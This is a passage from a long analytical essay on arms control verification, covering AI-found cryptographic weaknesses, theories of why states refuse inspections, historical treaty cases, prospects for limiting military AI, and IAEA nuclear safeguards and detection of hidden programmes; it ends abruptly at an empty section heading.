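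The chance of rediscovery looks higher now. Public researchers took several years to catch up with GCHQ, and they had to think of the idea unaided. Anthropic and OpenAI made their separate finds apparently within a few months of each other, and everyone else knows there is something to look for. One of the Reuters sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and pointed to estimates that Chinese models are only about 90 days behind American ones. If a lead in general ability carried over directly to cryptography, a pause of that length would use up about two-thirds of it. It may not carry over directly, because the work also takes expert mathematicians and a decision to devote compute to it. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research Americans could not, and that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

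The findings' existence stayed secret for at most a few months after the summer, compared with 27 years for GCHQ's. By 30 November, two days before the official warning, the press had begun to report a pause at OpenAI. The early disclosure was partly deliberate, because the companies and the NSA wanted people to replace their encryption, whereas GCHQ had no such reason to disclose its findings. The methods are still secret, so it is too early to compare how long they will stay secret with how long GCHQ's did.

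Companies also have much less reason this time to resist secrecy about methods of breaking encryption. In the 1990s they wanted to sell strong encryption, which the NSA was trying to restrict. No reputable company wants to sell ways of breaking its customers' encryption, and all of them want customers to trust the replacement. They do, however, want to sell AI models that are good at mathematics, and the same skill found the weaknesses. Keeping a few findings secret does their business little harm, but limiting the models' ability to make such findings could mean weakening a product that people pay for, and controls on products that companies wanted to sell are the ones that failed before.

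## How military and civilian uses separate, and what that does to inspection

A government can ask its own companies to hold back and then check that they have, but a foreign rival has no obligation to comply and will want proof that any restraint is mutual. When two rivals agree to limit a weapon, each has a detection problem, because it is hard to gather enough information to notice a violation. Letting in each other's inspectors also creates a disclosure problem, the risk that the inspectors learn secrets beyond what they came to check. Both problems are much worse for some dual-use technologies than for others.

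### Why states refuse inspectors

Two rivals who cut their forces in step could keep the same balance of power for less money, yet they seldom agree to do so. The usual explanation is that each fears the other would cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find this incomplete, because a state could remove the fear by allowing unrestricted inspections. They argue that states refuse such inspections because any that can detect cheating can also show a rival how to defeat them.

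In their model, one state can arm in secret while the other watches. An attempt to arm costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. If it fails, the watching state notices it with probability *τ*. The agreement saves the two states *S* in total, compared with what would follow its collapse, and the watching state can offer up to that amount as a reward for compliance. New weapons would be worth *G* more to the cheat than being punished. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the reward can deter cheating if:

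(*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)) × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

The left side is the cheat's expected loss, since the agreement ends if the weapons appear or if the watching state notices a failed attempt. The right side is the expected gain. Suppose an attempt has a one in ten chance of success, costs 1 and would bring a gain of 50, while the agreement is worth 10. The expected gain after subtracting the cost is 4, so the watching state must notice at least a third of failed attempts to deter cheating.

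Suppose an agreement holds only if the watching state can notice at least a third of attempts to cheat. If spies and satellites can do that, the two states don't need inspections. If not, the arming state has to let inspectors in. But beyond some level of access, the watching state would do better to attack with what it has learned than to keep the agreement. If it reached that point once inspectors could notice 60% of attempts, any access that let them notice between a third and 60% would support an agreement. If it reached that point at 25%, no level of access would. If inspections revealed nothing else of military value, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

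Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is the starkest of Coe and Vaynman's cases. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996. Inspectors needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question his Special Security Office to confirm this, because the office had hidden the programmes, but it also protected him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed visits to the most sensitive sites. American officials took this as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

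The model assumes that both sides know how much inspections would harm the inspected state. By Coe and Vaynman's own account, senior American officials largely did not know this about Iraq. A state may therefore turn away inspectors for defensive reasons and still look guilty, which is one way monitoring produces a false alarm.

### Distinguishability and integration

The technology partly determines how much inspectors have to see and how much else they learn. Vaynman and Volpe relate the detection problem to distinguishability, which they break down into four attributes.

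Military and civilian versions of a technology can differ in their physical properties and in how they are developed. A warship differs from a merchant ship in size, shape and material, whereas some of the organisms used in biological weapons are microscopic and also have peaceful uses. If the military and civilian versions need the same equipment and manufacturing methods, a state can develop most of what it needs for a weapon through legitimate work.

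Deployment patterns can distinguish military from civilian technologies that are otherwise alike. In the 1970s both superpowers launched civilian rockets from large sites above ground but kept their missiles in underground silos on isolated ranges. The last attribute is how quickly a state can turn a civilian product into a weapon. If conversion takes a year, other states have a year to notice. These attributes also affect how much performance a state must give up to disguise a weapon. A navy could once make a steel warship look like a merchant vessel, but only with changes that made it a worse warship.

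Integration, which governs the disclosure problem, has two attributes. Pervasiveness is the range and depth of a technology's uses, and marginal cost is the cost of developing and deploying one more unit. Vaynman and Volpe borrowed both from economists' work on "general-purpose technologies" such as the steam engine. They grade integration separately for the armed forces and the civilian economy because the two can differ. For example, armies use artillery everywhere, but civilians hardly use it.

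Suppose two countries agree to ban armed drones and inspect each other's drone factories. The inspectors may discover weaknesses in unarmed military drones that share parts with the armed ones. If they visit a base, they will see whatever else the air force keeps there. They also learn which civilian factories could make weapons in a war, and therefore which ones to bomb. They may pick up trade secrets about batteries and motors too. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns much less about the rest of a country's forces, because nuclear technology is expensive, has few uses and is usually kept separate from everything else.

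### The four combinations

Each of the two dimensions can be high or low, which gives four combinations. The table shows what Vaynman and Volpe expect for each combination and which cases they assign to it.

| | Uses easy to tell apart | Uses hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Neither problem is serious, so technology leaves most kinds of agreement open. *2 cases: long-range rockets since 1970; space technology, 1957–1970* | Detection is the main problem. States can accept intrusive inspections of a narrow range of activities. *6 cases: nuclear; chemical; biological, 1915–1953; long-range rockets, 1944–1970; firearms, 1520–1840; hypersonic vehicles* |
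| **Many uses** | Disclosure is the main problem. States rely on their own intelligence or restrict what inspectors may see. *16 cases, including warships, aircraft, artillery, armoured vehicles and modern firearms* | Both problems are serious, and agreements should fail. *5 cases: cyber weapons; drones since 2006; motor vehicles; space technology since 1970; biological since 1953* |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right cell the "dead zone". Inspectors there would need a close look to tell a weapon from a civilian product, and that look would also reveal a great deal else about the inspected state. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the least access that would deter cheating is more than the state can safely give.

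To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe tried to cover every technology states have armed themselves with since the industrial revolution, counting only complete weapons and the vehicles that carry them. They drew on existing lists of military technologies and checked the result against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. This gave 24 technologies, five of which changed enough over time to count twice, making 29 episodes. For each episode they graded the technology, then looked at whether states had reached an agreement, how they monitored it, and whether negotiators had worried about detection or disclosure. They judged that 23 episodes strongly supported the theory, one supported it moderately, five were neutral, and none counted against it.

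Most agreements in the largest group, which covers technologies with many uses that are easy to tell apart, have the expected form. For eight kinds of weapon, states relied entirely on national technical means and their own other intelligence. When states allowed inspectors, they limited where and when the inspectors could go. The Korean armistice confined inspectors to designated ports of entry, and the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe restricted the timing and location of visits.

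### Rockets that began to look different

In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. American intelligence had already located the main Soviet space facilities. But the civilian and military programmes used "the same boosters and launching facilities", according to an American estimate of 1962, so a photograph of a rocket on its pad did not show what the rocket was for. The Americans asked to inspect both missile sites and space launch sites, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. The Soviets also had sufficient reason to refuse a freeze regardless of inspection, because it would have left them with fewer missiles than the United States.

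By the end of the decade, space launchers and missiles had become distinct. Space launchers grew larger to lift heavier loads, and still flew on liquid fuel from well-known sites. Missiles went into hardened silos, and later onto mobile launchers that had no civilian use. In 1971 American analysts could easily tell the two apart. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and agreed with the Soviet Union to limit long-range missiles in SALT I in 1972 and SALT II in 1979.

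Coe and Vaynman instead explain the same success by better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the 1971 estimate attributed the change to the rockets, not to better cameras. That is fairly weak evidence, because analysts writing about Soviet rockets would describe the rockets anyway. The two explanations also depend on each other, since a sharper picture of two identical launch pads would not have settled much, and a distinctive silo is useful only to someone who can photograph it. Both conditions improved between 1964 and 1972, so comparing the two negotiations cannot show which mattered more. By the 1970s the superpowers also had similar numbers of weapons, which made limits easier for both to accept.

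Shorter-range missiles on mobile launchers were harder to watch because crews could move them at night. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on these missiles. American officials concluded that they could not accept their own proposal once they realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in American factories, where they might learn about stealth technology and radar.

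The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, let each side station inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants. The Soviet plant made a permitted missile, the SS-25, whose first stage was almost the same as that of the banned SS-20. American engineers devised an X-ray scanner that measured the second stage inside its closed canister, so inspectors could tell the two missiles apart without seeing the rest of the design. The treaty also allowed other intrusive visits, but all inspections were to end after a set period, leaving each side to rely on its own intelligence.

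According to Coe and Vaynman, Soviet leaders had also reassessed the risk and decided that the generals opposed inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence, whose exposure would be embarrassing but would not affect the balance of power. This reassessment and a better-designed inspection were enough to make an agreement possible, even though the technology was no less integrated than before. A disclosure problem that looks severe at the start of talks may therefore become less severe.

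Most of these limits have since lapsed. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of violating it. New START limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads and allowed inspections, but the inspections stopped in 2020 during the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no treaty limit on the number of long-range missiles either country could deploy.

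The obstacles to renewed arms control were political, since missiles had become no harder to tell from space launchers. According to Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, officials in Washington, Beijing and Moscow worry that if they seem eager for talks, the other side will demand concessions in unrelated disputes. A Russian official who wanted new limits would have to overcome colleagues who preferred to save those limits as a bargaining chip for negotiations over Ukraine. Governments may therefore lack a reason to sign an agreement even when military and civilian technologies are easy to tell apart, which can make it easier to verify.

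### Satellites that began to look alike

Space technology moved in the opposite direction. Early satellites did a few specialised jobs, and American intelligence could usually work out what each Soviet one was for. A 1966 report on possible Soviet bombs in orbit concluded that "it would be extremely difficult to conceal such a program". The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned such weapons but did not provide for inspection of satellites, because American officials thought their own intelligence was good enough.

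In the 1970s, civilian and military satellites began to follow similar orbits. After the Moon landings, crewed spaceflight turned towards space stations and the Space Shuttle, which could meet other craft in orbit for many purposes. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. As military and civilian uses became harder to distinguish, the technology also became more integrated into both military and commercial activity. Armed forces came to depend on satellites for navigation, surveillance and targeting, while companies began to sell satellite services to shipping firms and surveyors.

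Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89. The first round included the dispute over the Space Shuttle. In 1984 the Reagan administration gave Congress both the detection problem and the disclosure problem as reasons for refusing a comprehensive ban. It said such a ban was impossible to verify, because some systems built for other purposes could also attack satellites. Inspections might help in principle, it said, but the information they disclosed could "create an unacceptable risk".

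Reagan was keen on missile defence, part of which might have gone into space, so his administration may have called a ban unverifiable because it did not want one. The officials' stated reasons are therefore weaker evidence than they appear. A comparison with missiles is more convincing. The same two governments signed SALT II in June 1979 while the first anti-satellite talks were stalled, and agreed to inspections under the INF Treaty in 1987 while the last round was making no progress. Bad relations cannot fully explain why they agreed on one technology and not the other in the same year, though they may have valued anti-satellite weapons more than the missiles they gave up.

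### Battleships and aircraft between the wars

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited the tonnage of the great powers' battleships and aircraft carriers, but did not provide for inspections. Nobody could mistake a battleship, with its heavy guns and armour, for a freighter, and each battleship took years to build. The British Admiralty thought it "clearly unnecessary" to send inspectors to count ships or measure guns. Spies would miss small violations of the tonnage limits, but these did not matter much. Without inspections, countries also did not have to show rivals the other ships in their yards.

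Proposals to limit armies and air forces in the same period failed. Factories that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could expand its army at short notice. France insisted on inspections, mainly to make sure Germany complied. Britain refused, partly because its stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", according to an Admiralty memorandum that Coe and Vaynman quote. Britain had promised to defend France against a German attack, and the French would have learned from an inspection that it could do little to keep that promise.

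Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections could have verified such limits, because Allied inspectors had supervised Germany's disarmament after 1919 and both the British and the French thought the system worked. Vaynman and Volpe describe those inspections as less successful. Inspectors had to cover some 7,000 factories and separate general machinery from machinery made specially for weapons. Much of the machinery could be used for either purpose, and one firm, Rheinmetall, made artillery under the pretence of railway work. Germany had just lost a war and had little choice about admitting inspectors, so an undefeated great power would presumably have been even harder to inspect.

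The naval limits restrained spending on large warships for more than a decade, but broke down in the mid-1930s after political changes in Germany and Japan. Other governments could see the new ships coming and had time to respond, but this warning did not keep either country in the treaties.

### Drones and cyber weapons

Drones moved into the dead zone within about twenty years. Vaynman and Volpe rate the military drones of 1982 to 2006 as easy to distinguish from civilian ones, with many military uses and few civilian uses. Competition among makers of small unarmed drones then lowered prices, and armies and industries found new uses for the drones. Many military drones now look the same as civilian ones, and a soldier can turn a camera drone into a weapon by attaching a grenade. Governments have discussed limits on armed drones since 2006 but have not agreed on any.

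Cyber weapons are an extreme case. Vaynman and Volpe define them as uses of information technology to break into computer systems or disrupt them. They have almost no physical properties to observe, and a program that finds security flaws so the owner can repair them works much like one that finds flaws to exploit. To verify a ban, inspectors would have to read a government's software on the same machines it uses for everything else. Disclosing a weapon that relies on an undiscovered flaw would also make it useless, because anyone who learned of the flaw could fix it. A government therefore could not prove how many such weapons it had without losing them.

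It is hard to learn much from agreements that never happened, though. Drones and cyber weapons are cheap, useful and fairly new, and many governments would not want to limit them even if verification were easy. Motor vehicles, another of the five cases in the dead zone, are the clearest example of this difficulty. No treaty limits them, which Vaynman and Volpe count as strong support for their theory. But Coe and Vaynman remark that a ban on vehicles might cost the civilian economy too much to be worthwhile, regardless of what inspectors could see. Vaynman and Volpe rated the lack of agreements on early firearms and hypersonic vehicles as neutral evidence because other factors made arms control unattractive, and motor vehicles arguably deserve the same rating.

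### How much the 29 episodes prove

Vaynman and Volpe both developed the theory and graded the cases, so knowing how each case turned out could have affected their grades. They published their criteria and a case study of every technology, so others can check their judgement. The grades are coarse because a technology can score only high or low on each dimension, and much depends on where they drew the line between the two.

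Vaynman and Volpe give chemical technology and biotechnology since 1953 the same grades: both are hard to distinguish and have few military uses but many civilian ones. Yet they place chemical technology among those with few uses and biotechnology in the dead zone. They justify the first choice by saying that chemical weapons had a niche role in armed forces, but this was equally true of biological weapons. The chemical weapons treaty has intrusive inspections and the biological one has none, so each technology ends up in the category that predicts its outcome.

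Coe and Vaynman attribute the failure of interwar limits on air forces to the difficulty of telling civilian aircraft from military ones, but Vaynman and Volpe grade aircraft as easy to distinguish for the whole period from 1903 to 2020. Although Vaynman co-wrote both papers, the disagreement suggests that two careful readings of the same history can produce different grades. The grade was not adjusted to fit the theory, since a lower one for the interwar years would have given the theory another success.

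The evidence better supports the half of the theory about how easily military and civilian uses can be told apart. States reached some kind of agreement in all 18 episodes where the uses were easy to tell apart, but in only four of the 11 where they were hard to tell apart. This is a large difference for such a small set of cases. In three of the 18, victors imposed limits on a defeated country, but leaving those out does not change the pattern.

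The effect of integration is much less certain. Among the 11 technologies that were hard to distinguish, states agreed to limits on three of the six with few uses and one of the five with many. Moving chemical technology into the dead zone would make the rates nearly equal, at two of five and two of six. Integration may still explain why states chose one form of monitoring over another, as with warships, which nobody wanted to inspect. But the theory predicts only "modest" prospects in the two middle cells, which is loose enough that both the failed missile freeze and the successful nuclear inspections count as strong support.

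Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement*, a later book that catalogues about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, offers a political explanation that competes with the technological ones. It argues that upheaval inside a rival state creates openings for agreements. A government that is 90% sure its rival would cheat will not bother to negotiate. If a change of leadership brings that estimate closer to 50%, an agreement becomes worth the risk, provided that inspections are strict enough to catch cheating. The INF Treaty came at such a time, when Moscow had new leadership and a scandal and an election defeat had weakened Reagan at home.

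This account better explains why the treaty came in 1987 rather than 1983, while Vaynman and Volpe's better explains why it covered missiles rather than anti-satellite weapons. Vaynman and Volpe ask what difference technology makes when other factors are equal, and they don't claim that it decides the outcome alone. Their question is reasonable, although other factors have seldom been equal in the history of arms control.

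### From weapons to artificial intelligence

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall firmly in the dead zone and attempts to limit military AI to face "insurmountable challenges". They think military AI systems will probably look like civilian ones, with any signs of their purpose buried in the code, so an inspector would need access to a system's inner workings to tell what it was for. They also expect governments to fear that even limited access could expose other secrets, because so many weapons and commercial products will depend on AI.

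AI was not among the 24 technologies, however, and the study left out the ones that most resemble it. Vaynman and Volpe excluded components and supporting technologies, such as semiconductors, satellite navigation and powerful computers, because these are not weapons in themselves. They say that most of these would fall in the dead zone and that no treaty limits them. Including them would have overstated the theory's success, since governments had little reason to want such treaties anyway. The exclusion was fair, but it means that the forecast for AI extends a pattern found in weapons to a different kind of technology. Some governments may also want limits on AI much more than they ever wanted limits on components such as vacuum pumps.

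The INF scanner is a reason to think the challenges might be overcome. Inspectors at the Soviet plant could tell a banned missile from a permitted one by measuring the part that differed, without needing to understand the whole missile. An agreement on AI could likewise limit something easier to check than a system's purpose, such as the amount of computing a site does. Measuring computing would not reveal whether the work was military, so the limit would have to cover civilian work too, which would be a much greater burden on governments and companies.

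Coe and Vaynman suggest other ways to ease the trade-off. A neutral organisation could carry out the inspections and report only whether a state was complying. Both sides would have to trust it to report cheating and keep everything else secret, and Iraq had good reason not to. Better sensors can also replace some inspections, as satellites did in the 1970s. Open societies are easier to monitor without inspections, because journalists and companies publish much of what an inspector would want to know. This could help two open countries agree, but it helps much less when one country is open and the other is closed.

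When a technology is in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe advise governments to regulate behaviour instead of capabilities. States may be unable to verify that a satellite cannot attack another, but they can often see when one has. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* similarly predicts that negotiators will concentrate on weapons they can monitor well and on actions that both sides should avoid. Such rules require much less inspection, but a government can respond to a violation only after the damage is done. That may be acceptable for a minor intrusion into a computer network, but it would be a poor way to restrain a weapon whose first use could decide a war.

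## Monitoring nuclear programmes

States have let inspectors into their civilian nuclear plants for more than half a century, partly because such plants reveal little about a country's military forces. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, every member except the five states that had already tested a nuclear weapon promises never to acquire one. These members also accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

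A government that wants a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. It can take material from plants that the IAEA inspects, which the agency calls diversion, or make its own in secret plants. Careful accounting may catch diversion, but finding a secret plant takes satellite images, chemical traces, trade records or informants.

### Accounting for declared material

Inspectors audit a nuclear plant's records of its nuclear material. They add what entered the plant to the opening stock, subtract what left and what remains, and call any shortfall "material unaccounted for". They compare this shortfall with the "significant quantity", the amount the IAEA considers enough for a first nuclear weapon, which is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) reports that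 the agency's standard goal is to detect the loss of a significant quantity within a month if the material is ready for use in a weapon, and within three months if it is still in spent reactor fuel.

Inspectors can account for fuel rods easily by counting them. Plutonium is harder to track in a reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent fuel in acid to extract it. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to produce about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Japan could be building an irresistible terrorist target, experts say*. At a plant handling that much, a measurement error of 1% would leave an uncertainty of 80 kg in the year's total, ten times the significant quantity.

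An inspector who wants a false alarm rate of 5% would have to ignore any shortfall below about 132 kg (1.645 times the uncertainty). A thief who took 8 kg would then set off the alarm about 6% of the time, compared with 5% if nothing were missing. For a 95% chance of detection, the thief would have to take about 263 kg, enough for more than 30 bombs. Lyman cites a similar 1990 calculation for Rokkasho by Marvin Miller of MIT, which gave 246 kg.

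More frequent checks help to a limited extent. If the same plant balanced its material accounts every month, the uncertainty would fall to about 7 kg, and a sudden theft of 8 kg would raise the alarm about one time in three. But twelve checks a year, each with a 5% false alarm rate, would produce at least one false alarm in nearly half of all years. A thief who took less than a kilogram a month would still be almost impossible to detect. The calculation assumes that inspectors can measure the material inside the pipes on the day of each check, which they often can't.

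Real plants have had shortfalls of this size. By 1994 a Japanese fuel factory could not account for about 69 kg of plutonium, most of it apparently dust stuck inside the equipment. The operator spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing the equipment to bring the figure below 10 kg. The National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) reports that staff at some American sites defined the material left in the pipes as the difference between what went in and what came out, and never measured it. Any stolen material would therefore have been recorded as still in the pipes.

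An accident at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, was an unplanned test of the plant's nuclear material accounting. The operator had told an IAEA symposium in 2001 that the plant had a fully working system of near-real-time accounting. A pipe later leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium, more than 20 significant quantities, and the plant's accountants noticed an anomaly only after eight months. They were still the first to notice, because several of the safety instruments were broken.

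### Seals, cameras and tank gauges

*Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) reports that IAEA planners knew from the start that measurements could not reliably detect the loss of a significant quantity at Rokkasho. They therefore added what the agency calls containment and surveillance. Plutonium can leave a heavily shielded building only through a few openings, which inspectors can fit with seals, cameras and radiation detectors. A theft of 8 kg may be far too small to appear in the accounts, but the plutonium would still have to pass the detectors.

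Rokkasho has about 70 camera systems and more than 50 measuring or monitoring systems. Twelve cameras cover the ponds that hold spent fuel, and six more are under water in the unloading bays. Detectors in the canals between the bays and the ponds show whether fuel is moving in or out. Gauges record the liquid level in the tanks, so an operator who sent plutonium somewhere unusual would also have to falsify the readings of the neighbouring tanks. Inspectors analyse their own samples in an on-site laboratory.

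These measures make theft much harder, although it is difficult to quantify how much. Inspectors could not check every pipe before the builders closed the radioactive cells, and they spend much of their time reviewing camera footage. The equipment was also expensive, in part because the agency shares some of it with the Japanese authorities and must prove that nobody has tampered with the data. Ehinger and Johnson still consider well-trained inspectors inside the plant the most valuable resource, but the agency has few of them. According to IAEA figures, a core group of about 275 inspectors covers more than 1,300 sites, and in 2021 they verified about 27,900 seals, roughly 100 each.

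Seals and cameras also work only while they stay in place. If a seal breaks or inspectors lose access, the inspectors must measure everything again, which brings back the errors that seals and cameras were meant to avoid.

### Reconstructing a past programme

Showing that a country has declared everything is harder than confirming that what it declared exists. In March 1993 South Africa announced that it had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them. Inspectors easily confirmed that the declared uranium was in storage. To find out whether there was more, they used the enrichment plant's old records to recalculate its output day by day. Their result agreed with the declaration to within 25 kg, which is about enough for one bomb but only about 5% of the stock, a good result for this kind of audit.

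South Africa cooperated fully and had a small programme. The National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials*, a chapter of the same 2005 study, expects much more difficulty with the large nuclear powers. The American government's plutonium accounts are 2.8 tons short, probably because early measurements were poor. The chapter estimates that the United States and Russia could each hide material for several hundred weapons without the accounts revealing it, while Britain, France and China could each hide enough for one or two dozen.

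Inspectors can reduce uncertainty about past plutonium production by examining old reactors. Neutrons change the impurities in a reactor's graphite, so the mix of titanium isotopes in a sample shows how much plutonium the reactor could have made over its lifetime. The error may be as low as 2%. For the American reactors at Hanford, which made about 76 tons, that would still leave about 1.5 tons in doubt.

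### Swabs and air samples

Enrichment and reprocessing leave microscopic particles on walls, pipes and clothing. Inspectors wipe surfaces with filter paper, and a laboratory measures the isotopes in the particles. The results can show how highly uranium was enriched at the site, or when plutonium was separated there. North Korea told the IAEA in 1992 that it had separated plutonium once, in a small amount, but the samples indicated that it had done so several times. The National Academies consider it highly likely that swabs would reveal any significant enrichment or reprocessing at a site inspectors can visit.

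Inspectors cannot tell from a particle alone how it reached a site. In 2003 they found particles of highly enriched uranium on Iranian centrifuge equipment, and Iran said the particles had come with second-hand parts from abroad. Later tests on Pakistani components largely supported this explanation.

Air sampling can in principle find an unknown site, but it works much better for plutonium reprocessing than for uranium enrichment. Reprocessing releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that is very hard to trap. A 1999 IAEA study estimated that a continuous sampler could detect a small reprocessing plant from more than 100 km downwind, and that 26 stations could cover the parts of the Middle East where somebody might plausibly build one. A centrifuge plant making one significant quantity a year might release between 0.01 and 1 gram of enriched uranium, so the same 26 stations could detect such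 plants in only a tiny fraction of the region.

### How centrifuges shrank the footprint

Analysts find nuclear plants in aerial and satellite images by their size, heat, power lines and nearby construction. This method worked very well for the plants of the early Cold War. American aircraft photographed Israel's Dimona reactor during construction in the late 1950s, and analysts used satellite images to identify China's main production sites before they started up. In 1986 American analysts confirmed that a North Korean reactor was running when they saw steam coming from its cooling tower.

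The National Academies estimate that a reactor making ten significant quantities of plutonium a year would give off about 250 megawatts of heat, as much as a small city. The gaseous diffusion plants that first enriched uranium were also easy to see. They pumped uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers that each enriched it only slightly, so the plants were huge and used enormous amounts of electricity.

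A centrifuge plant producing the same ten significant quantities a year would need about 10,000 centrifuges, a floor roughly 100 metres square and about 300 kilowatts of power. A diffusion plant doing the same work would use about 50 times as much electricity, or roughly 15 megawatts. A satellite analyst looking for a site that uses 300 kilowatts would have to consider many ordinary factories and warehouses. For one bomb a year, the centrifuge building could be about a tenth of the size. American analysts missed the Soviet Union's switch to centrifuges in the 1960s, even though they knew where its enrichment sites were.

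A hidden programme still needs raw uranium and a plant to turn it into gas. Ten significant quantities require between 40 and 80 tons of raw uranium a year. Satellites can easily spot mines and mills, so uranium supply may now be easier to monitor than enrichment. Finished weapons are the hardest to find, because a building the size of a house could hold hundreds of them and even unshielded plutonium is detectable from only about 100 metres away.

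### Detecting nuclear tests

A nuclear test is the most conspicuous part of a weapons programme. Five days after the first Soviet test in August 1949, an American aircraft picked up radioactive dust over the North Pacific, and President Truman announced the test before the Soviet government did. Most later tests took place underground, but seismometers can detect them. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, while an earthquake slides one block past another, so the two produce different patterns of seismic waves.

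The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force, but most of its monitoring network is running. The plan includes 170 seismic stations, 80 stations that sample the air for radioactive particles, and others that detect sound in the oceans and the atmosphere. More than 20 of the seismic stations detected North Korea's first test in October 2006, although the explosion was equivalent to less than 1,000 tons of TNT. About two weeks later, a station in northern Canada detected radioactive xenon consistent with the test. The presence of this gas distinguishes a small nuclear explosion from a large conventional one.

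Very small nuclear tests, or tests in a large underground cavity that muffles the shock, could still escape notice. Some signals also remain disputed. In September 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash over the southern ocean that resembled a nuclear explosion. A White House panel concluded that it probably was not one, but many intelligence analysts disagreed.

Detecting a nuclear test gives little warning, because by then the country already has a working device. A country may also never test. The United States dropped the Hiroshima bomb without first testing that design, and South Africa built six weapons without a test. In 1977, though, Soviet satellites found a site that South Africa had prepared for a test, and the Soviet Union told the United States.

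### Purchases and people

Enrichment plants need special metals, vacuum pumps and electronics, and a country that cannot make them has to buy them abroad. Governments watch for suspicious orders through export licences, customs records and intercepted messages. British and American intelligence followed Abdul Qadeer Khan's centrifuge sales to Libya this way. This method works poorly against a country that makes its own parts. Most of the goods also have innocent uses, so an order can be weak evidence of what the buyer intends.

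The National Academies judge that people are usually the best source of information on nuclear programmes. South Africa's secret weapons programme employed about 1,000 people over its lifetime, and never more than 300 at once. If each of 300 workers independently had a one in a thousand chance of talking each year, the chance that at least one would talk within five years would be nearly 80%. Real workers don't decide independently, since the same fear or loyalty may keep all of them quiet, but a government can never be sure it has screened out everyone who might talk.

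The IAEA can ask for confidential interviews. Some campaigners have proposed going further, with national laws requiring citizens to report violations and protecting those who do. Such laws would probably help most in countries where the courts could protect a whistleblower, which are seldom the countries that worry inspectors most.

Informants can also mislead, or tell the truth to people who don't believe them. Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected in 1995 and told inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its forbidden weapons. Many officials gave more weight to what he revealed about past concealment than to this claim.

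### How long hidden sites stayed hidden

The table lists five well-known cases, counting from the start of the work to its public exposure.

| Site | Time hidden | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq's uranium enrichment programme | About nine years, 1982–1991 | Defeat in war, a defector, and inspectors with sweeping powers |
| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran | About two years, to August 2002 | An exiled opposition group |
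| Fordow enrichment plant, Iran | At least two years, to September 2009 | Western intelligence; Iran declared it days before three Western leaders announced it |
| Reactor near Dair Alzour, Syria | About six years, 2001–2007 | Photographs from inside the building, which Israel obtained |
| Enrichment hall at Yongbyon, North Korea | About a year and a half by North Korea's account, to November 2010 | North Korea, which showed it to visiting American scientists |

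Routine inspections of declared material exposed none of these sites. People or documents from inside the country were important in three of the cases. The figures measure how long the sites were hidden from the public, but governments sometimes learned of them earlier. American, British and French intelligence, for example, had watched Fordow for some time before its exposure. Iran's centrifuge work began in the mid-1980s, long before it built Natanz, so the programme stayed secret for much longer than the plant.

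Syria's reactor shows the limits of satellite monitoring. In 2005, while Syria was building it, the National Academies called hiding plutonium production "practically impossible", largely because reactors give off so much heat. American analysts had noticed a puzzling building in satellite images, but its plain exterior did not reveal what was inside, and an unfinished reactor gives off no heat. They became confident that it was a reactor only after seeing other photographs in 2007. Israel bombed the site that September, before the reactor had started. The National Academies' claim was probably right about operating reactors, but detecting a reactor only when it starts leaves much less time to respond.

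North Korea's centrifuge hall was in a building analysts already knew, inside a complex they had watched for decades. Visitors saw what their hosts said were 2,000 centrifuges. Building such a hall so quickly would have been difficult without practice, so many analysts concluded that North Korea had another enrichment site.

Some of the delay was legal, because the IAEA's original rule required a country to describe a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Iran could therefore argue that in 2002 it did not yet have to declare Natanz, although it had broken other rules by experimenting with undeclared uranium. The agency's newer rule requires a country to report a plant as soon as it decides to build it.

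The National Academies describe the American record up to 2005 as good, saying that in every known case the United States learned of a weapons programme well before the country had a bomb. American analysts were often less accurate about the details. In 1962 they thought that China's enrichment plant could not produce weapons material before 1965, but China tested a bomb made with uranium from the plant in October 1964. India's 1974 test surprised them, although they knew India was capable of one. The record of known cases also excludes any programme that nobody ever found or that a government abandoned before anyone noticed.

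### Iraq, missed before 1991 and wrongly accused in 2003

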